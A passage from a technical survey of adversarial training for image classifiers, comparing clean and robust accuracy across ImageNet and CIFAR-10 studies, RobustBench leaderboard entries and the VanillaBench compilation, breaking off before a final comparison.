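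Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, started from pretrained weights and gave ConvNeXt a convolutional stem. This replaces the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of ordinary convolutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, list both groups' results:

| Network | Study | Start | Epochs | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
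|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | Random weights | 300 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | Pretrained | 250 | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | Random weights | 300 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | Random weights | 300 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | Singh and colleagues | Pretrained | 100 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
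| ConvNeXt-L with stem, tested at 320 × 320 pixels | Singh and colleagues | Pretrained | 100 | 78.2% | 59.4% |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | Random weights | 300 | 78.9% | 59.6% |

The three base-sized networks are too close to rank. For the large ConvNeXt, pretraining and the stem seem to have saved computation without raising accuracy. Singh's version used about a third as much computation for adversarial training as Liu's and scored one point lower on clean accuracy and 0.8 points lower on robust accuracy.

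Testing this network on images of 320 by 320 pixels instead of 224 by 224 added 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 points of robust accuracy without further training. A normally trained network may also gain from larger images, so a fair comparison would test both at the same resolution.

The measured accuracy of these networks also depends on the test images. Liu's group reported accuracies on a random sample of 1,000 validation images, and Reznik and colleagues confirmed them. On that sample, Swin-L has 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy, 0.8 and 2.7 points higher than in the table. The sampling margins are about ±2.5 and ±3.0 points, so chance can explain both differences. An older ResNet-101 from Liu's group has 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy on the same images.

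### AdvXL: a billion images

Wang and colleagues then scaled adversarial training much further with AdvXL, which trains transformers with up to a billion parameters on up to a billion images. It trains in two stages, which takes about a twentieth of the computation that full-size images and strong attacks throughout would require. The first stage uses shrunken images, usually 112 by 112 pixels, and weak attacks, usually one-step PGD. The second stage is much shorter and uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and three-step PGD.

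Tests with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone show how the shortcut affects accuracy:

| Training | Clean | Robust (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size images in both stages | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| **Standard two-stage recipe** | **73.0%** | **52.5%** |
| Without the second stage | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| One-step attack in the second stage | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| Three-step attack in the first stage | 71.8% | 52.5% |

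Shrinking the images lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, which accounts for part of the gap between this network and a normally trained one. A weaker attack in the second stage raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 points. A stronger attack in the first stage lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and left robust accuracy unchanged.

Images collected from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses a text encoder, a network that converts each caption into a list of numbers. The image classifier learns to produce a similar list for the matching image and dissimilar lists for other images in the batch. The attack alters each image to make this matching worse. The classifier trains on the altered images, while the text encoder's weights stay fixed.

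Wang and colleagues increased the size of the network, the number of distinct images and the length of training:

| Network | Data | Images processed in stage one | Clean | Robust (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | Adding ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
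| ViT-L/16 | Adding ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | Adding ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | Adding LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | Adding DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied data helped even when the amount of training stayed the same. For ViT-L/16, adding ImageNet-21K raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Training about three times as long on the larger dataset added another 1.4 and 2.2 points. Longer training on ImageNet alone had brought diminishing returns. The larger ViT-H/14 was barely more robust than ViT-L/16 when trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points more robust when ImageNet-21K was added, so the larger network seems to need more data to benefit fully.

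A further short stage with images of 336 by 336 pixels brought ViT-H/14 to 83.9% clean accuracy and 69.8% under AutoAttack. The billion-parameter ViT-g/14 had the same clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy. ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much computation as Liu's Swin-L and was 5.0 points more accurate on clean images and 11.4 points more robust.

Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the same networks without adversarial training. Their ViT-g/14 is more accurate on clean images than the normally trained ViT-B/16 of Rebuffi and colleagues, but it is also more than ten times as large and was trained on about a thousand times as many images. A ViT-g/14 trained normally on the same data would probably be more accurate than either.

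### Starting from DINOv3

Diffusion representation alignment raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, as it had on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues started from DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained without labels, and adversarially trained all the weights for 100 epochs. They used TRADES with three-step PGD and a robustness weight of 10. Some runs added four million generated images.

| Training | ConvNeXt-B clean | ConvNeXt-B robust | ViT-B/16 clean | ViT-B/16 robust |
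|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| With alignment | 74.53% | 51.77% | 76.23% | 52.95% |
| With generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. Generated images improved robustness more than alignment did in both networks, but alignment improved clean accuracy more in the ViT-B/16. The clean-accuracy gains from generated images, 2.49 and 0.92 points, are small compared with those on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the ImageNet runs used four million generated images, only about three times the number in the original training set, whereas the CIFAR-10 runs with generated images used at least 20 times the number in the original dataset.

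Pretraining mattered more than alignment for the ViT-B/16. The network reached 70.69% clean and 48.06% robust accuracy when trained from random weights, compared with 74.67% and 54.88% when it started from DINOv3 and trained with generated images. Alignment raised clean accuracy by 3.08 points from random weights and by 2.19 points from DINOv3. When Huang and colleagues used DINOv3's features instead of diffusion features as the alignment target, training collapsed within a few epochs, even with a much lower weight on the alignment term.

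These methods did not clearly beat a long run of conventional adversarial training. Liu's ConvNeXt-B, trained from random weights for 300 epochs, had 76.0% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy, almost the same as the aligned network with generated images. The TRADES weight of 10 may have held back clean accuracy in the DINOv3 experiments, since higher weights lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the TRADES weight doesn't explain why plain adversarial training from DINOv3 was also 6.4 points less robust than Liu's network. The shorter training schedule is a more likely cause of that gap.

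### One ViT-B/16 baseline for several recipes

Huang and colleagues report no normally trained versions of their ImageNet networks. For ViT-B/16, the closest baseline is the 82.64% clean accuracy that Rebuffi and colleagues measured. Several other groups adversarially trained ViT-B/16 at 4/255, so the same baseline gives a rough comparison of their recipes. Asterisks mark robust accuracies measured with 20-step PGD, which are probably too high. The other robust accuracies are from AutoAttack or a stronger combination of attacks.

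| Study | Recipe | Clean | Gap to 82.64% | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Random weights, 300 epochs, two-step PGD | 76.88% | 5.8 | 54.15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Random weights, full-size images | 75.5% | 7.1 | 54.5%* |
| Wang and colleagues | Random weights, standard AdvXL | 73.0% | 9.6 | 52.5%* |
| Liu and colleagues | 300 epochs, three-step PGD | 74.7% | 7.9 | 49.7% |
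| Huang and colleagues | Random weights | 70.69% | 12.0 | 48.06% |
| Huang and colleagues | DINOv3, 100 epochs | 73.75% | 8.9 | 51.62% |
| Huang and colleagues | DINOv3, generated images, alignment | 76.86% | 5.8 | 55.53% |

The gap in clean accuracy ranges from 5.8 to 12.0 points for a single architecture and budget, and the two recipes with the smallest gaps are also among the most robust. A better recipe could therefore avoid much of the loss in the weaker runs without giving up robustness.

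Only the first row is a paired drop. The gaps for the DINOv3 networks are probably too small, because normal training from the same pretrained weights would likely give a higher baseline. Liu's figures come from the sample of 1,000 images, so they are less precise than the others.

### Networks with separate clean and robust modes

Some networks trained on adversarial images are more accurate on clean images than normally trained ones. The best-known method is AdvProp, from 2019. Xie and colleagues suspected that mixing clean and adversarial images lowers accuracy because the two produce different statistics inside the network, which batch normalisation then averages. AdvProp gives each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. For each batch, it generates adversarial images using the adversarial layers, passes the clean and adversarial images through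 their own layers, and trains on the sum of the two losses. After training, it discards the adversarial layers.

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of the larger EfficientNet-B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. Four ResNets gained between 0.4 and 0.8 points. Small networks benefited most from weak attacks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6% with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 77.1% with 4/255, while EfficientNet-B7 did best with the larger budget.

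Rebuffi and colleagues also measured robustness to attacks, which the AdvProp paper had left out. They used a ViT-B/16 and an even smaller set of separate parameters. A vision transformer processes a learned list of numbers, the classification token, alongside the image patches. Their network has one token for clean images and one for adversarial images, which adds only 768 parameters to 86 million. The loss is:

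> α · loss(clean image, clean token) + (1 − α) · loss(attacked image, adversarial token)

α sets the weight on clean images. At test time, the choice of token switches the network between clean mode and robust mode. The table gives results for α = 0.5, with robust accuracy measured under 40-step PGD at 4/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
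| Both kinds of image, one token | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both kinds, two tokens, in clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both kinds, two tokens, in robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |

In clean mode, the network was 0.92 points more accurate than with normal training but had essentially no robustness. The gain is therefore not an exception to the drop in clean accuracy that comes with robustness, since the adversarial images served only as data augmentation.

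With α = 0.4, clean mode reached 83.76% clean accuracy. Robust mode reached 78.25% clean accuracy, 4.39 points below normal training, and 49.55% accuracy under the stronger combination of attacks. Compared with purely adversarial training, robust mode gained 1.37 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.60 points of robust accuracy.

A network with both modes doesn't avoid the trade-off either, because someone has to choose the mode before knowing whether an image is adversarial. Rebuffi and colleagues also blended the two tokens into one to give a single network intermediate behaviour. An equal blend had 81.49% clean accuracy, and giving the clean token more weight raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. One blend, from a network trained with α = 0.5, had 83.36% clean accuracy. They chose it for its average accuracy on variants of ImageNet, without considering attacks.

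The clean-mode gain is larger on CIFAR-10, where transformers overfit easily and benefit more from augmentation. A small transformer trained normally from random weights had 94.63% clean accuracy. With two tokens, it reached 97.07% in clean mode with a training budget of 2/255 and 96.34% with 8/255.

The strength of the training attack also affected clean accuracy. When Rebuffi and colleagues used one-step attacks instead of two-step PGD, the robust mode had 0% robust accuracy, and the clean mode's accuracy fell to between 81.0% and 81.3%, below that of normal training. Adversarial images apparently improved clean accuracy only when they continued to fool the network.

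These experiments cast doubt on some of the small drops in clean accuracy in the AdvProp paper. In that paper, when Xie and colleagues trained networks on clean and adversarial images without separate layers for each, a ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy and an EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 trained on such a mixture with fully shared parameters both had almost no robustness. The same may be true of the AdvProp networks, although the small CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained on half-clean batches kept most of its robustness.

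Rebuffi and colleagues also say that AdvProp's training attack is weaker than its budget suggests because it targets a random class. This could explain why the EfficientNet-B3 trained only on adversarial images lost just 3.5 points.

### How much of the rise is a smaller drop

Two paired results separate the rise in clean accuracy from the change in the drop:

| Measure | ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, 2020 | ViT-B/16 of Rebuffi and colleagues, 2022 | Change |
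|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, normal training | 75.80% | 82.64% | +6.84 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 63.86% | 76.88% | +13.02 |
| Drop | 11.94 | 5.76 | −6.18 |
| Robust accuracy | 34.96% | 54.15% | +19.19 |

The adversarially trained ViT-B/16 of 2022 is 13.02 points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of 2020. With normal training, the gain is 6.84 points. The other 6.18 points come from the smaller drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes in the ViT-B/16. Adversarial training multiplied the ResNet-50's error rate by 1.49 and the ViT-B/16's by 1.33, so the relative increase in errors shrank proportionally less than the drop in points.

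Network size probably explains part of the ViT-B/16's smaller drop. It has more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, and widening the ResNet-50 had already cut the drop to 8.56 points in 2020. The ViT-B/16's drop is only 2.80 points smaller than that wider network's, though the transformer is also much more robust. Bai and colleagues still measured drops of roughly 10 points in 2021 for networks about the size of the ResNet-50.

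The ViT-g/14 from AdvXL, the most accurate of these robust networks, has 20 points more clean accuracy than Salman's ResNet-50, but this rise cannot be divided in the same way because the ViT-g/14 has no normally trained counterpart. Its drop would equal the ViT-B/16's if normal training on the same data gave 89.7% clean accuracy, and would be larger if normal training gave more.

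## What the RobustBench record shows over time

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the 2017 network has 7.64 points less clean accuracy than the normally trained reference model, and the most robust network of 2024 has 1.10 points less. Almost all of this improvement came from networks trained with external or generated images. The most robust networks trained only on CIFAR-10 images have 85% or 86% clean accuracy, slightly less than the 2017 network, but their robust accuracy is 58%, compared with 44% for the 2017 network.

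These are gaps to one fixed WRN-28-10 (94.78% clean accuracy), not paired drops.

### CIFAR-10 entries from 2017 to 2024

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 CIFAR-10 entries at ℓ∞ 8/255, not counting the reference model. About half of them used only CIFAR-10 training images. The leaderboard marks entries that use external data because, as Croce and colleagues explain, such data give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. The external images often come from a set that Carmon and colleagues introduced in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

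Generated images don't count as external data on the leaderboard, presumably because the generator can learn from CIFAR-10 alone. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used them on a large scale. Gowal's earlier paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), has entries with and without external images. The most robust recent entries without any added images come from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli et al., first released in 2021) and *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (Chen et al., 2024).

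The table gives the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench records for each model, whether from AutoAttack or another attack.

| Year | Model | Network | Added images | Clean | Gap to 94.78% | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 7.64 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang (TRADES) | WRN-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 9.86 | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon | WRN-28-10 | External | 89.69% | 5.09 | 59.53% |
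| 2020 | Gowal | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 9.49 | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Gowal | WRN-70-16 | External | 91.10% | 3.68 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Addepalli | WRN-34-10 | None | 85.32% | 9.46 | 58.04% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 6.24 | 64.20% |
| 2021 | Gowal | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 6.04 | 66.10% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | WRN-70-16 | External | 92.23% | 2.55 | 66.56% |
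| 2023 | Wang | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 1.53 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Chen | WRN-34-20 | None | 86.10% | 8.68 | 58.09% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 1.10 | 73.71% |

### Networks trained only on CIFAR-10's images

For networks trained without added images, the gap in clean accuracy widened from 7.64 points in 2017 to 9.86 in 2019, while robust accuracy rose by 9.04 points. In late 2020, the most robust such entry on RobustBench was Gowal's, with 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. The 2024 record is only 0.81 points higher on clean accuracy and 0.95 points higher on robust accuracy.

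Of the twelve entries without added images that have robust accuracy above 56%, eleven have clean accuracy between 84.98% and 86.54%. The twelfth, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli and colleagues, 2022), has 88.71%. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui and colleagues, 2020) has two entries with slightly lower robust accuracy and clean accuracy of 88.22% and 88.70%. These three are the only entries without added images that have more than 87% clean accuracy and more than 50% robust accuracy.

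These exceptions could simply have sacrificed robustness for clean accuracy, but other entries with the same architectures suggest otherwise:

| Network | Exception | Compared with | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | Addepalli 2022 | Addepalli 2021 | 88.71% vs 85.32% | 57.81% vs 58.04% |
| WRN-34-10 | Cui 2020 | Zhang 2019 (TRADES) | 88.22% vs 84.92% | 52.86% vs 53.08% |
| WRN-34-20 | Cui 2020 | Rice 2020 | 88.70% vs 85.34% | 53.57% vs 53.42% |

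In each pair, the exception has about 3.3 points more clean accuracy, and the two robust accuracies differ by less than a quarter of a point. Cui's and Zhang's entries used a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, so the last comparison is not quite equal. A ResNet-18 trained with the 2022 method also had 5.47 points more clean accuracy and 1.42 points more robust accuracy than Addepalli's ResNet-18 of 2021.

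Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone can therefore exceed 85% clean accuracy. In these three cases, their gap to the reference model shrank by about a third with little or no loss of robustness. The smallest gap at this level of robustness is still 6.07 points.

Among entries trained without added images, smaller clean-accuracy gaps come with much lower robust accuracy. The next table gives the highest clean accuracy among these entries at several minimum levels of robust accuracy.

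| Robust accuracy of at least | Highest clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 86.10% | 8.68 |
| 57% | 88.71% | 6.07 |
| 35% | 90.25% | 4.53 |
| 30% | 91.51% | 3.27 |
| 25% | 92.80% | 1.98 |

The entries in the last three rows date from 2019. Recent methods might well reach higher clean accuracy at those levels of robustness, but few researchers now aim for a robust accuracy of 30%.

### External and generated images

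Gowal's two 2020 entries are the leaderboard's clearest comparison of training with and without external images, because they come from one paper and use the same architecture. The WRN-70-16 trained with external images had 5.81 points more clean accuracy and 8.73 points more robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 3.68 points below the reference model's, compared with 9.49 points for the version trained without them. Croce and colleagues also found in their 2021 analysis of the leaderboard that extra data eased the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but every highly robust model still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than normally trained models.

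The first generated images improved robustness almost as much as external images did, but they were less useful for clean accuracy. Rebuffi's 2021 WRN-70-16 had 66.56% robust accuracy with external images and 64.20% with a million generated ones, a difference of 2.36 points. Its clean accuracy differed by 3.69 points, at 92.23% with external images and 88.54% with generated ones. Gowal's network used 100 million generated images and still had only 88.74% clean accuracy.

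By early 2023, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, every top-ranked CIFAR-10 model without external data used images from a diffusion model. That paper's WRN-70-16 was trained with 50 million images from a newer kind of diffusion model. Its clean accuracy is 4.51 points higher than that of Gowal's network, which used twice as many images, so the number of images cannot explain the improvement. Better images and the long training described earlier probably both contributed. The network also surpassed every entry with external images in robust accuracy.

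Generated images helped small networks too. A PreActResNet-18 from Gowal's 2021 paper has 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. It is about as robust as Chen's much larger WRN-34-20, the record holder without added images, and has 1.25 points more clean accuracy.

Bartoldson's network is the most robust on the leaderboard, but a 2023 entry had already reached the same clean accuracy. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, by Xu and colleagues, trained a WRN-28-10 with 10 million generated images to 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. The highest robust accuracy therefore rose between 2023 and 2024 without any gain in the highest clean accuracy among adversarially trained networks.

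*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) builds a neural ODE (a network that transforms its input through a differential equation) on Rebuffi's WRN-70-16 trained with external images. It raised clean accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73% but lowered robust accuracy by at least 2.36 points. Under AutoAttack alone, robust accuracy appeared to rise from 66.58% to 71.28%, but RobustBench flags that result as potentially unreliable. When evaluators also used adversarial images made for Rebuffi's original network, robust accuracy fell to 64.20%.

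### Mixtures of a standard and a robust network

Only two ℓ∞ entries have higher clean accuracy than the reference model. They are the combinations of a normally trained ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained WRN-70-16 mentioned earlier. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the one with 95.19%, and *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the one with 95.23%.

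Each network gives every class a probability, and the mixture takes a weighted average:

> mixed probability = (1 − α) · standard network's probability + α · robust network's probability

The weight α lies between 0.5 and 1. The method depends on robust networks being much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, which Bai and colleagues found in many published models. This holds even when the correct answers are for attacked images and the wrong ones are for clean images. Normally trained networks lack this property, because an attack can make them almost certain of a wrong answer.

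Suppose α is 0.8 and the image is an unaltered cat. The standard network gives cat a probability of 1, while the robust network wrongly predicts dog with low confidence, giving dog 0.45 and cat 0.35. The mixture gives cat 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.35 = 0.48 and dog 0.8 · 0.45 = 0.36, so the standard network's output corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attack makes the standard network give truck a probability of 1, while the robust network gives cat 0.6 and truck 0.1. The mixture gives cat 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 and truck 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28, so it still predicts cat because of the robust network's output.

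When the standard network gives one class 100%, the robust network can overrule it only under this condition:

> robust network's lead for its own answer over the standard network's answer > (1 − α) / α

With α = 0.8, the lead has to exceed 25 percentage points. In the example, the lead was 10 points for the clean image and 50 for the attacked one. With α = 0.5, it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so an attacker would only have to fool the standard network.

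MixedNUTS increases the difference in confidence without retraining either network. It sets the standard network's confidence in its top class to 100% on every image, so an attack cannot make that network more confident in a wrong answer than in a correct one. It also passes the robust network's class scores through a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters, which widens the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. An algorithm sets these parameters and α to maximise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a chosen level.

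Giving one class a probability of 100% removes the gradients that many attacks need, so Bai and colleagues built stronger attacks for their own system. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.08% under standard AutoAttack and 69.71% under the stronger attacks. RobustBench ranks the system by the lower figure.

Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that sets α separately for each image. Bai and colleagues adapted this network from a detector of adversarial images and trained it on attacks that included a version of AutoAttack. Earlier research had found that such detectors can miss kinds of attack they were not trained on. The entry's robust accuracy of 68.06% might therefore be too high, because RobustBench measured it with an attack closely related to one used in training. But Bai and colleagues report that another group found their mixed classifier more robust than its robust component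 to types of attack not used in training.

The additional clean accuracy of MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing comes from a network that never had adversarial training, so neither entry shows that adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy by less. The leaderboard has two single WRN-70-16 networks trained, like the robust halves of the mixtures, with 50 million generated images, and both have about 93.3% clean accuracy. Compared with these networks, MixedNUTS has about 1.9 points more clean accuracy and is between 1.0 and 1.4 points less robust. Adaptive smoothing has about 2.0 points more clean accuracy and is between 2.6 and 3.0 points less robust.

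The mixtures are an improvement for someone choosing a classifier, because they offer higher clean accuracy for a small loss of robustness. But every image has to pass through at least two networks, and the mixtures may still have lower clean accuracy than the standard ResNet-152 that the user already has, which is a more natural baseline than the smaller WRN-28-10.

### ImageNet entries at 4/255

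The ImageNet table in the *RobustBench* documentation by Croce and colleagues has only one normally trained reference model, a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy. A negative gap means the robust model is more accurate. The selection includes models from earlier sections and *MIMIR* (Xu and colleagues, 2023), whose Swin-L has the highest robust accuracy in the documentation as of May 2026.

| Year | Model | Network | Clean | Gap to 76.52% | Robust |
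|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MIT library | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 13.96 | 29.22% |
| 2020 | Wong, fast training | ResNet-50 | 55.62% | 20.90 | 26.24% |
| 2020 | Salman | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 12.50 | 34.96% |
| 2020 | Salman | WRN-50-2 | 68.46% | 8.06 | 38.14% |
| 2022 | Mo | Swin-B | 74.66% | 1.86 | 38.30% |
| 2022 | Debenedetti | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 2.76 | 47.60% |
| 2023 | Liu | Swin-B | 76.16% | 0.36 | 56.16% |
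| 2023 | Singh | ConvNeXt-L with stem | 77.00% | −0.48 | 57.70% |
| 2023 | Liu | Swin-L | 78.92% | −2.40 | 59.56% |
| 2023 | *MIMIR* | Swin-L | 78.62% | −2.10 | 59.68% |
| 2024 | Chen | WRN-50-2 | 68.76% | 7.76 | 40.60% |
| 2024 | *MixedNUTS* | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | −4.96 | 58.50% |

Liu's Swin-L has a clean accuracy 2.40 points above the reference only because the reference is a ResNet-50, a smaller and older network. A normally trained Swin-L would be much more accurate than Liu's. Even a normally trained ViT-B/16, which is smaller than Swin-L, reaches 82.64%, 3.7 points above Liu's network.

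The gaps compare models of the same architecture only for the three ResNet-50s, all from 2020 or earlier, so the table cannot show whether a ResNet-50 loses less clean accuracy with current methods. The two WRN-50-2 entries suggest that the improvement might be small. From the 2020 entry to the 2024 entry, clean accuracy rose by 0.30 points, which is within the noise of the 5,000-image subset, and robust accuracy rose by 2.46 points.

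For Swin-B, too, robustness improved far more than clean accuracy. Liu's model has 1.50 points more clean accuracy and 17.86 points more robust accuracy than Mo's from a year earlier. Most of the rise in clean accuracy down the table coincides with a change of architecture.

As on CIFAR-10, *MixedNUTS* has the highest clean accuracy because one of the models it mixes, a ConvNeXtV2-L, is normally trained. The mixture has 2.56 points more clean accuracy than Liu's Swin-L and 1.06 points less robust accuracy.

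### The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 entries

At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 gap has disappeared when measured against the same 94.78% reference. In 2020, Gowal's WRN-70-16 had 90.90% clean accuracy without external images, a gap of 3.88 points, and 94.74% with them. Wang's WRN-70-16 of 2023 has 95.54% clean accuracy, 0.76 points above the reference, and 84.97% robust accuracy. Wang's WRN-28-10, which has the same architecture as the reference, still reaches 95.16%, so the larger network isn't the whole explanation. But Wang also trained on millions of generated images, which the reference did not use. Adversarial training at this budget may therefore still reduce clean accuracy, but any loss is now small enough for better data to offset.

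### Selection, ranking and changing networks

Researchers submit their own models to RobustBench, and those with unremarkable results have little reason to do so. The entries are therefore not a random sample of adversarially trained networks, and the average gap across them is not an estimate of the average drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training.

Strong models are missing as well. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entry from a paper newer than 2024, so it lacked the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues, which beats the top entry on both measures. The ImageNet table in the documentation lacks AdvXL, by Wang and colleagues, whose ViT-g/14 has higher clean accuracy than any listed model and is 11 points more robust. According to Croce and colleagues, the full leaderboard has a few models that the documentation omits.

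Ranking by robust accuracy also affects which models researchers choose to publish. Addepalli's 2022 network ranks one place below the 2021 network because it is 0.23 points less robust, although its clean accuracy is 3.39 points higher. On ImageNet, *MIMIR* leads Liu's Swin-L by 0.12 points of robust accuracy, or six of the 5,000 test images, but has slightly lower clean accuracy. The top-ranked entry's clean-accuracy gap is therefore likely to be larger than its level of robustness requires.

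The networks also change from row to row. The CIFAR-10 record passed from a WRN-34-10 to a WRN-94-16, while the reference remained a WRN-28-10. One way to remove this difference is to compare only entries that are themselves WRN-28-10s:

| Year | Model | Added images | Clean | Gap to 94.78% | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon | External | 89.69% | 5.09 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal | External | 89.48% | 5.30 | 62.76% |
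| 2021 | Rebuffi | 1 million generated | 87.33% | 7.45 | 60.73% |
| 2021 | Gowal | 100 million generated | 87.50% | 7.28 | 63.38% |
| 2023 | Wang | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 2.34 | 67.31% |
| 2023 | Xu | 10 million generated | 93.69% | 1.09 | 63.89% |

Gowal's 2021 network and Wang's 2023 network have the same architecture, yet the gap shrank by 4.94 points between them and robust accuracy also rose, so larger networks cannot account for most of the recovery in clean accuracy. The remaining gap is larger than it looks because nobody has replaced the reference model with a WRN-28-10 trained normally on the newer data. The reference model was already on the leaderboard in late 2020, with the same 94.78%, before any of the entries with generated images existed.

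## VanillaBench: the same models compared with outside baselines

VanillaBench, a compilation by Bunzel, compares the clean accuracy of robust models with that of normal classifiers published elsewhere. The robust models' average loss is 12.01 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 17.88 points on ImageNet when the baseline is the best normal classifier. The losses are 7.59 and 8.52 points, respectively, when the baseline is a normal network of the same or a related architecture. The compilation contains several errors, but correcting the ones that the leaderboard reveals changes these averages by less than half a point, far less than changing the baseline does.

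### Models and baselines

Papers on robustness usually report a new model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of a normal model. If a robust model has 84% clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether making it robust lowered that figure by 2 points or 10. Bunzel set out to supply the missing comparison for all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards, using only published accuracies and training no networks. The leaderboards cover 98 models for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget, 20 for CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5, 30 for ImageNet, and 38 for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes and larger accuracy losses.

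Most of the baselines come from Papers with Code, a website that collects benchmark results. For each dataset, Bunzel took the best classifier, the median classifier and the median of the ten best. The year-matched baseline is the best classifier published up to the year of the robust model. For the architecture-matched baseline, Bunzel looked up the normal accuracy of each robust model's architecture in public model collections and the original papers, and used a related network where no figure existed.

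The table gives the mean losses in percentage points:

| Baseline | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | ImageNet ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 12.01 | 7.71 | 17.88 |
| Best classifier up to the same year | 11.92 | 7.70 | 17.76 |
| Median of the ten best | 11.79 | 7.50 | 16.73 |
| Median classifier | 11.41 | 7.11 | 9.48 |
| Same or related architecture | 7.59 | 3.50 | 8.52 |
| Same architecture only | 7.92 | 4.04 | 8.52 |

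Matching by year changes little because the best accuracies of normally trained models date from 2020 on CIFAR-10 (99.50%) and 2022 on ImageNet (91.00%). Using the median instead of the best model matters on ImageNet, where the website's 105 entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, the website has only 20 to 22 entries with a median of 98.90%, so even the median model is exceptionally accurate.

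The ten most robust models do better than the average entry. They trail the best classifier by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 points on ImageNet.

### One network against several baselines

The WRN-94-16 of 2024, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, compares with six baselines as follows:

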